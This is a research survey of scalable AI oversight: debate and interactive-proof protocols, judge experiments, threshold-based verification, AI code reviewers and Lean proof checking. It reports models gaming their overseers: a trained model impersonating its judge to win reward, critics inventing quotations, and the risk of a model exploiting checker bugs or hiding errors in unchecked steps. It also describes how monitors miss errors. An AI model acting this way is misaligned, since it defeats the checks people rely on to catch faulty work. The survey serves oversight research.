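Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, argue that debate may be unrealistic in assuming that two models have equal ability, that both have a reason to argue properly, and that one of them is truthful. Instead, they propose an interactive proof in which a single model, the prover, answers questions from a verifier that doesn't assume the answers are correct.

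The main method requires the result to be robust, meaning that it stays the same if up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the human answers behind it change. The prover commits to an answer for every human judgment the computation uses, then proves, without human input, that these answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier then picks some of the answers at random and asks people whether they are right.

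If the claimed result is false, more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers must be wrong. The chance that $m$ random checks miss all of them is therefore less than:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong, about $1/\varepsilon$ random checks give a good chance of finding a wrong one, and $3/\varepsilon$ checks find one about 95% of the time. When 1% of the answers are wrong, $3/\varepsilon$ is 300 checks, whether the computation uses 10,000 human judgments or 10 million.

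But if only one answer in 10,000 is wrong and the result depends on it, 300 checks find it 3% of the time. Finding it 95% of the time would take 9,500 checks. The problem is unavoidable, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method of this kind works for all computations. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all. In a debate, an opponent who knows which answer is wrong can expose it with one human judgment.

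Chen and colleagues use the example of checking a long legal contract without reading all of it. If one bad clause makes the contract unacceptable, the result isn't robust. They suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human slips, but not against a dishonest prover that falsifies the decisive answers. With five answers for each of 10,000 clauses, the prover has to change only three of 50,000 answers to hide a bad clause, a smaller share than the one in 10,000 it would have to change with one answer per clause.

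A second method needs only one query, but the oracle must have a special algebraic structure. A database can have that structure, but there is no reason to expect human judgment to have it.

Honest provers may also have trouble passing. The theory lets the prover query the oracle for every answer, but a real model would usually have to predict what people would say. If it is wrong about 1% of the answers, it passes 300 checks only 5% of the time. The verifier could allow some disagreement, but then $\varepsilon$ has to be well above the rate at which the model and people normally disagree. Human graders disagree on about 10% of pass-or-fail decisions, so many results may not be robust enough.

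Mistakes by the human checker cause the same difficulty. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a protocol that rejects a claim as soon as one check fails, so each extra check gives the checker another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Smaller checks can help if people make fewer mistakes on them. In one example, five small random checks of a matrix multiplication met the target error rates, while redoing the multiplication with the same total effort did not. But the researchers assumed how mentally demanding each task was, and their simulations used only language models.

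### Rewinding the prover

A prover that learns which answers the verifier will check can adjust them to fit. Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the prover commit to its answers in advance, using checksums or cryptography. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on the verifier's control of the computer running the model. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, and restores the saved state before asking the next one, so the model can't use earlier questions to adapt its answers. This fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore.

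The method was tested on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that guessed the digit from six visible pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and used the majority result to decide whether the image showed a given digit.

The number of sets ranged from 256 to about 67 million, but the verifier needed only 74 to 80 oracle answers at every size. So few were enough because the result would hold even if about 30% of the answers changed. On the largest computation, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation, although this ratio would shrink if oracle answers took longer to obtain than in the experiment, where they came from a precomputed table.

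This shows the method works as designed, but it is weak evidence about real oversight. Guan and colleagues chose images for which the result was robust. They also note that a verifier could have estimated the majority from about as many random samples without a prover. The method is meant for computations that process the answers further or choose later questions based on earlier ones, and the experiment did neither.

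### Debates in front of real judges

In most debate experiments, the judge reads an entire short debate, and the researchers measure how often the verdict is right. These experiments therefore test whether arguments help a judge, but not whether one judgment can replace thousands.

Studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2023 setup used by Michael and colleagues in which the consultant argues for the correct answer only half the time. In a 2024 study, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and their accuracy fell as a result.

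The early results depended on what the judge could see. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues then found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in this setting, especially when the debaters had been optimized to be persuasive. But hiding the text artificially handicaps the judge, and much of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting the relevant passages. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested model judges on a wider range of tasks and found that, without hidden information, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

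More recent studies with people have used judges who lack knowledge or hold mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of them started with a false belief about the general topic. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

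The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. The debate group also started less accurate, so it had more room to improve. The reported percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, which are too small to rule out chance as the cause of the nine-point difference in final accuracy. Having several people vote after a debate raised group accuracy to 62.5%, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted more, but this requires more human judgments.

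Model judges had mixed results in the same study. When the researchers didn't give them any beliefs in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after a debate, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences. They had one model propose an answer to a programming or logic problem and another agree or disagree with it. A weaker model that could see the full problem then judged the answer. Some judges were much weaker than the debater. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, solved 12.5% of the logic problems on its own, while the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%.

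Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the two pairs where debate didn't help, the judge was gpt-oss-20B, which had checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16% to 31% with one.

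Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals changed few verdicts. For tasks like these, one good critique may therefore be as useful as a full debate. The explanation is still tentative, though, because it rests on only five pairs of models.

### Persuasive debaters

Debate also assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a lie. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can weaken that advantage. They had models write debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to use a manipulative technique, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some cases and an innocent suspect in others.

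The manipulation shifted the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, with an error range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. This probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one model judge. But training also selects for whatever persuades the judge, so the experiment is a reasonable test of what a trained debater might learn to do.

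Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They used reinforcement learning to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, and it received a higher reward for a critique when the judge rejected the solution.

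Without critiques, the model learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With critiques, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. Without critiques, accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining, and a model trained with an answer key reached 77.3%.

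The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge favored longer text. Even with the limit, the critic learned to object to nearly everything, including when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations, and a rebuttal by the solver then helped. This differs from Elasky and colleagues' result, perhaps because training can reward critics for bluffing. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current methods, debate training will lead debaters to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them.

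Wrong verdicts may do more damage in debate training than wrong labels do in ordinary training. Lechner and colleagues construct problems that a model can learn with only $d$ mistakes if the judge is perfect. If $k$ verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to $d \times k$. In ordinary training, $k$ wrong labels eventually lead to only about $k$ mistakes. These are worst-case results, but they suggest that a low error rate for the judge doesn't guarantee a low error rate for the model.

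### Which assumptions hold on real tasks?

The protocols save human judgments in different ways, so they fail on different kinds of work.

| Protocol | Human judgments needed in theory | What has to be true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination | One | The opponent finds a bad step, and the judge assesses it correctly | Mathematical proof; related experiments in which a critic helped some judges |
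| Doubly-efficient debate | A number that doesn't depend on length, but about 20 million in the published version if answers vary | The honest debater can do the whole computation, and small errors have little effect | Mathematical proof |
| Sensitivity debate | About $\rho^d$ | The conclusion doesn't depend on a few of the smaller claims | Mathematical proof |
| One prover with random checks | About $1/\varepsilon$ | The result survives a share $\varepsilon$ of wrong answers, and the prover can supply the human answers | Mathematical proof; an experiment with handwritten digits |

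The assumptions about opponents and judges have been tested on real tasks and hold only some of the time. There is much less evidence for the assumptions about sensitivity and robustness. Researchers could measure robustness by listing the human judgments behind a finished project's conclusion and changing some of them to see when the conclusion changes. The conclusion of a survey of many papers may well hold even if 1% of the judgments are wrong, while a proof usually won't.

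Cross-examination is therefore the best fit for long proofs, but it saves work mainly on invalid ones, as splitting a proof into parts does. If Bob finds no error, his failure is the only evidence that the proof is valid. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proofs are valid, and Bob finds the error in 63% of the invalid ones, as GPT-5 did on Hard2Verify. Even if the judge never makes a mistake, 376 proofs remain, and 366 of them are invalid. Experts would still have to read all 376 unless they had a much better opponent or some other reason to trust them.

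## When can a cheap check stand in for an expensive one?

If experts know only that a proof passed a check, they have no way to choose among the 376 that remain. If a verifier gave each proof a score from 0 to 1, the experts could accept the highest-scoring proofs unread, discard the lowest-scoring ones, and spend their time on the rest. A filter such as OSVerify only discards work, so experts still have to read everything it passes.

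Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study this kind of two-stage checking in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. They call the cheap check, such as a model's score, weak verification, and the expensive one, such as an expert's careful reading, strong verification.

### Two thresholds

Suppose a solution's score $w$ is the true probability that it is valid. An expert check costs $c$, accepting an invalid solution costs $L_A$, and rejecting a valid one costs $L_R$. The expected cost of each choice is:

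$$\text{check: } c \qquad \text{accept unread: } (1-w)\,L_A \qquad \text{reject unread: } w\,L_R$$

Accepting becomes cheaper as the score rises, and rejecting becomes cheaper as it falls. The best policy is therefore to reject below one threshold, accept above another, and check everything in between:

$$t_{\text{low}} = \frac{c}{L_R}, \qquad t_{\text{high}} = 1 - \frac{c}{L_A}$$

Kiyani and colleagues prove that two thresholds are also optimal when the penalties apply to the false acceptance and false rejection rates.

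In an example with invented numbers, an expert check takes 1 hour, accepting an invalid solution causes 20 hours of repairs, and rejecting a valid one wastes 5 hours of work. The thresholds are then 0.2 and 0.95.

| Score | Solutions | Valid | Action | Cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 20 | Reject unread | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| 0.50 | 300 | 150 | Expert check | 300 × 1 = 300 |
| 0.98 | 300 | 294 | Accept unread | 6 × 20 = 120 |

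The total is 520 hours, compared with 1,000 for checking everything. The false acceptance rate is 1.1% and the false rejection rate is 4.3%.

The saving depends on whether the verifier's scores are calibrated and sharp. Scores are calibrated if they match the share of solutions that are valid, so that 98% of the solutions scored at 0.98 are valid. If only 90% of the top group were valid, the experts would accept 30 invalid solutions instead of 6, and the total would rise to 1,000 hours, eliminating the saving. Scores are sharp if most of them are close to 0 or 1. A verifier that gave all 1,000 solutions a score of 0.464, the overall share of valid ones, would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because every solution would go to an expert.

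The saving also shrinks as mistakes become more serious. If accepting an invalid solution wasted 200 hours, the upper threshold would be 0.995, and experts would have to read the top group too. For hard proofs, few candidates may reach the upper threshold. When 1% of candidates are valid, a proof that passes the trained version of OSVerify has only about a 1 in 12 chance of being valid. An expert would still have to read it, so two-stage checking becomes ordinary filtering again.

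### Adjusting the thresholds

Developers usually don't know whether a verifier's scores are calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as work arrives. The developer chooses a target for each error rate, and the system handles each solution as follows:

1. If the score falls between the thresholds, the strong verifier decides.
2. If the score is above or below both, the system accepts or rejects the solution without a strong check. At random, it sends a small share of these solutions to the strong verifier anyway.
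3. When the strong verifier finds an invalid solution, the algorithm raises the upper threshold if the solution had scored above it and lowers it slightly otherwise. Valid solutions adjust the lower threshold in a similar way.

With a 5% target, each rise in the upper threshold is 19 times as large as each fall, so the threshold settles where about 5% of invalid solutions score above it. The algorithm also gives random checks extra weight to account for the solutions that nobody checked. If it checks one in 20 of the high-scoring solutions, each check counts 20 times. Without random checks, the algorithm would never detect errors among the accepted solutions, and the threshold would stay too low.

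Kiyani and colleagues prove a limit on how far the error rates can stray from their targets, however bad the weak verifier is, but the limit can be loose. With random checks on 5% of high-scoring solutions and 10,000 invalid solutions so far, their formula allows the false acceptance rate to exceed its target by about 14 percentage points (at 95% confidence and a step size of 0.05). In their experiments, the rates were much closer to the targets, ranging from 4.3% to 5.4% when the targets were 5%.

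The savings were largest on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, a DeepSeek model scored each one, and the strong verifier was a program with access to the solution.

| Target for both error rates | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
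| 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| No strong checks | 33.6% | 0 |

With a 1% target, the system made 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. It had less room to cut strong checks on the hardest problems in MATH, the competition benchmark. Checking everything took 2.8 strong checks per problem and gave 63.5% accuracy, while 2 strong checks per problem gave 60%. The weak verifier's scores were less decisive on these problems and were often similar for valid and invalid solutions. The method therefore reduces strong checks least on hard problems, where experts most need the help.

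The strong verifiers in these experiments had access to the correct answers. For MATH, GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer. An expert reading a new proof has no such reference and sometimes makes mistakes, so the guarantee would cover agreement with the expert rather than the validity of the proof.

### Which steps to check

Two-stage checking can also apply to the steps within a task. An AI agent may take dozens of steps, and checking them all can cost far more than doing them. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured how much time and cost one verifier adds to a single output. In the worst cases, it increased the time 28.9-fold on instruction-following tasks and the cost 53.2-fold on coding tasks. More expensive verifiers weren't always more accurate.

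To find out which steps most need a check, Ro and colleagues introduced errors into workflows made up of several model calls. They changed a step's instructions, removed some of its context or replaced its output, and measured the effect on the final result. Over more than 15,000 runs, errors in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them. Errors in the first step came next, followed by those in steps that combined many earlier results. Their system, Sherlock, checks steps in that order until the budget runs out. A small trained model chooses the kind of verifier for each step by weighing the likely gain in accuracy against the cost.

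Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% compared with no verification. Its checks cost 26% less than those of a system that finds good workflows by trial and error. It also starts later steps before a check finishes and undoes them if the check fails, which cut running time by up to 48.7%. Starting early is safe only for steps that a program can undo, so it is not safe for steps such as sending an email.

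Sherlock's order of priority probably doesn't suit proofs. Errors in middle steps mattered less because later steps often repaired them, but a later step in a proof can't repair a false one that it relies on. The researchers also placed errors without trying to evade the checks, while a model could hide an error in a step that Sherlock tends to leave unchecked.

In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) choose which steps to check while a coding agent is working. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to score each action the agent proposes. The agent goes ahead unless the score is low, in which case it proposes alternatives and the small model picks the best. For training data, they took 500 successful runs by stronger agents and had several models suggest other actions at each step. They tried out each action, and GPT-5.6 graded the results.

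They tested the system with two agents on 500 programming tasks. Costs are multiples of the cost without any checks:

| What the system checked | MiniMax-M2.7: tasks solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Every step, using the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Three finished attempts, to pick the best | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
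| Fewer than 4% of steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

Selective checking did at least as well as the alternatives for about a third of the cost or less. But the gain for MiniMax-M2.7 was only about nine tasks in 500, not much more than the variation between runs. The cost figures also leave out the small model, although it scores every step. Without special training, the small model already reached 76.9% at 1.20 times the cost, so training mainly reduced the cost of checking.

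More checking sometimes made the results worse. Without checks, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 68.5% of a subset of 202 tasks. It solved 72.3% when one version of the small model compared alternative actions at 0.5% of steps, but 67.2% when that version compared them at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest this happened because the small model had learned to choose between clearly different actions, while the agent's alternatives were often nearly identical.

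*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics. A program first discards proposed steps with obvious faults, such as undefined symbols. A learned score then ranks the rest, and the system sends more of them to the verifier when the choice looks uncertain. On MATH, this solved 55.2% of problems with 44.8 verifier calls per problem, while a standard search method solved 51.8% with 64. That is 30% fewer calls, although the paper's abstract gives the reduction as 44%. Discarding faulty steps alone cut the calls from 64 to 58 and raised accuracy from 45.0% to 47.6%.

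### Combining weak verifiers

Several cheap verifiers together may be more reliable than any one of them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 open models of up to 72 billion parameters. Weaver uses them to choose among 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B writes to each question.

The verifiers differ greatly in quality, so Weaver gives the better ones more weight. It estimates their quality mainly from how often they agree. If $p$ is the share of valid answers, $t_i$ is the share of valid answers that verifier $i$ accepts, and $a_i$ is its false acceptance rate, then for any two verifiers:

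$$\Pr(\text{both accept}) = p\,t_i t_j + (1-p)\,a_i a_j$$

Weaver measures the left side directly and estimates $p$ from correct labels for about 1% of the data. With enough pairs of verifiers, it can then solve for their error rates.

On four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 72.2% for majority voting and the 91.9% that a perfect verifier would have reached. Averaging the scores of ten highly rated verifiers without weighting them gave only 69.1%, so Weaver's weights were important. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined score. This model kept more than 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

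The equation assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent. Two copies of one bad verifier would always agree, and the method could wrongly treat that agreement as evidence that both are accurate. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, a 2026 adaptation of Weaver, lets verifiers abstain but keeps this assumption. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding verifiers helped less and less because the verifiers had similar biases on hard examples.

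If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between 72.0% and 94%, even when they could use the correct answers.

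Even a unanimous vote may not be safe to accept without an expert. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. Some of these errors may be debatable, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Still, 9% is a high error rate for the cases that look clearest.

Better judges can still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that three frontier models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time on a test of preferences, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Mixing six frontier judges with five weaker ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel was right slightly less often than the three frontier models (91.5% compared with 93.3%). Because diversity alone doesn't guarantee accuracy,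 developers need to test a panel on work with known answers.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

Software companies already use cheap checks on a large scale. At OpenAI, an AI model reviews every pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want the reviewer's comments to maximize:

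$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose checking a comment takes half an hour and a false alarm wastes another half hour. If a missed bug would take five hours to deal with later, the comment is worth making when its chance of being right is above 18%. That threshold rises to 67% if the bug would take only one hour. Checking can take longer. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) described spending an hour on a comment that seemed wrong before finding that the reviewer was right.

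The reviewer finds more serious bugs and raises fewer false alarms when it can see the whole codebase and run code. When Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, gave a model only the changed lines, the model made many vague suggestions and reported errors that didn't exist.

Developers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and over 80% of reactions to the comments are positive. These figures suggest that the comments are useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer changes need bug fixes later, but give no number.

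The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss the same problems in both roles. Authors act on 46% of comments on AI-written changes and 53% of those on human-written ones. When the researchers gave the reviewer less compute, its ability to find known bugs also fell faster on AI-written code. They still consider the reviewer about as effective on both.

Trębacz says that developers have started to rely on the reviewer and may assume that its approval makes code safe to deploy. This is especially risky because its makers tuned it to avoid doubtful comments. A review without comments may mean that the code is fine, or that the reviewer left out a doubtful comment.

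### What AI code reviewers miss

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 changes that had each introduced a known bug into an open-source Python project. The best reviewers found about a third of the bugs and just under half of the most severe ones. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial product, found only 8.1% of the bugs, but 78% of its comments were useful, so a developer who judged it by its comments would think it was a good reviewer.

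These bugs may be harder to find than most, since the projects had accepted the changes that contained them. The researchers also used models to decide whether a comment identified the bug, and they didn't test OpenAI's deployed reviewer. But their results are a good reason to follow their advice not to let AI reviewers approve changes alone.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a similar tool that leaves approval to people. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted it. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but VentureBeat learned that this figure counts only comments that an engineer actively closed without a fix, so it excludes false alarms that everyone ignored. Anthropic has also described a bug that got past several human and automated reviews and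 took over a week to trace. When both models were later given all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't.

Developers elsewhere seem less satisfied. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% said AI review comments were incomplete at least half the time. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% from human reviewers.

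### Errors among the clear passes

Thresholds can become unsafe when the work changes. Suppose a developer calibrates a verifier on solutions of which half are valid, so that a score of 0.98 means a 98% chance of being valid. The developer then uses it on harder problems, where only 1% of solutions are valid. Even if the verifier is just as good at telling valid work from invalid work, the same score now means only a 33% chance:

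$$\frac{0.98}{0.02} \times \frac{1}{99} \approx 0.49, \qquad \frac{0.49}{1 + 0.49} \approx 0.33$$

A new generator that makes more convincing mistakes can cause the same problem, and so can training a generator against the verifier's scores. Random checks help detect such changes, but only after some invalid results have been accepted. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 results a week, and the invalid share rises from 2% to 10%. An expert who checks 5% of them would expect to find five errors instead of one, which should raise suspicion, but by then about 95 other invalid results would have got through.

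Random checks will often miss rare errors, such as a few mistakes in a long document. OpenAI uses an AI reviewer called Auto-review to approve its coding agent's riskier actions. According to OpenAI, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review, which approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. OpenAI says it still catches many of the actions people would want to stop, but an action it wrongly approves looks like any other approved action.

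The average error rate can also be low while the rate for one kind of work is high. Kiyani and colleagues prove their guarantee for all the work together, and their policy uses only the score, not the kind of work. If security code makes up 2% of the invalid work, an overall false acceptance rate of 1% could be 0.6% for routine code and 20% for security code. A company can send all security code to experts, but it may not know in advance which routine-looking changes affect security.

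## Do machine-checked proofs and tests remove the limit?

Thresholds and random checks are necessary because a verifier that takes little effort to run is sometimes wrong. In mathematics and some kinds of software, however, a check can take little effort and still be almost perfectly reliable. The author writes a formal proof, which spells out every inference in a precise language, and a small program confirms that each one is valid.

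### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as the most popular such system among mathematicians. In Lean, a statement is a type, or kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Suppose $P$ is "n is divisible by 4" and $Q$ is "n is even". A proof $h$ that $P$ implies $Q$ works like a function that takes a proof of $P$ and returns a proof of $Q$. If $p$ is a proof of $P$, then:

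$$\frac{h : P \to Q \qquad p : P}{h(p) : Q}$$

To check this step, a program only has to compare the statement that $h$ requires with the one that $p$ proves. If $p$ proves that n is divisible by 3, the two don't match and the program rejects the step. A long proof consists of many such steps, one inside another.

Lean's kernel does this. Every proof has to pass it, so nobody needs to trust the person or model that wrote the proof. Authors can't skip a step by writing "clearly". They can fill a gap with a placeholder named "sorry", but Lean reports every one.

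Until recently, the obstacle was writing the proofs. According to Hales, formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to formalize a 166-page OpenAI paper on fluid flow, which OpenAI formalized in 17 hours. The estimate is rough, and it compares human labor with the time that many AI agents took working together, but the time saved would be very large even if the estimate were ten times too high.

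### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked on it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. One expert reading at 15 minutes a page would need 62,500 hours, or about 31 years of full-time work.

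Computers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives times for two independently written checkers. One took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and the other took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, equivalent to about 3.5 hours on a single thread. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop Lean and its main library, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof are correct.

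Checking large proofs can still take a lot of computing. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recounts that he quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem. They compiled on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* (2026) describes a proof of 333,557 lines that took a day to build. This computing is a small burden compared with years of expert reading.

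The kernel is software, so it can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen any model do this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, on the assumption that they won't share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker that is formally proved never to accept a false proof, and it was the faster of the two Sutherland timed. Acceptance by such a checker is much stronger evidence than agreement among AI judges, whose errors are often correlated.

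### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what people intended. Buzzard gives a short example, which looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\forall a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

In Lean, the natural numbers $\mathbb{N}$ include 0, so this statement is false. Anyone can disprove it in one line:

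$$0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$$

Suppose someone asks a model to settle Fermat's Last Theorem but gives it a formal version that omits the theorem's requirement that the numbers be positive. The model could return a valid disproof that passes every checker but has no bearing on the real theorem.

A statement can also be true for the useless reason that nothing satisfies its assumptions. Mathematicians call such a statement vacuously true. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 7, because there are no such primes. Contradictory assumptions can be much harder to notice in a complicated theorem.

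Even careful projects make subtler mistakes. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe one in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. The theorem limits how densely spheres can fill a ball of radius $r$:

$$\text{density} \le \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{18}} + \frac{c}{r}$$

The intended statement has one constant $c$ for all packings, but the formal version allowed a different constant for each packing. In both versions $c/r$ goes to zero as the ball grows, so the famous limit still follows. However, the two statements are different theorems, and the mechanical check did not detect the difference.

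With the Riemann hypothesis, the statement was the easy part. The zeta function $\zeta$ has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2:

$$\forall s \in \mathbb{C}: \quad \zeta(s) = 0,\;\; s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\;\; s \ne 1 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The condition $s \ne 1$ is included because mathematicians leave $\zeta(1)$ undefined, while Lean has to give it some value. The statement and all its definitions were already in Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems that people have checked carefully. Loeffler and Stoll had published the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to Mathlib's statement.

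### Auditing the definitions

Mathlib lacks some of the definitions used to state other theorems. The table gives the extra material that a person has to read to understand each statement. The figures for Carleson's theorem come from *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026), and those for the Hodge conjecture and the finite simple groups come from Buzzard.

| Theorem | What a reader has to check beyond Mathlib |
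|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Nothing |
| Carleson's theorem | 170 lines |
| OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 | 55.6 KB, including 218 definitions |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines |

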